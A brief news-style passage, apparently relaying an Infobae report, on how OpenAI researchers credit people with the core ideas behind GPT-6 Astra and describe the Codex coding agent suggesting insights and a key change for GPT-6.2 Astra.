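OpenAI has disclosed a little about where its ideas came from. According to Infobae's account of the interviews, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, and AI helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with important insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex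 suggested a change. Colleagues who knew his idea in advance could still have failed to predict the version that worked.
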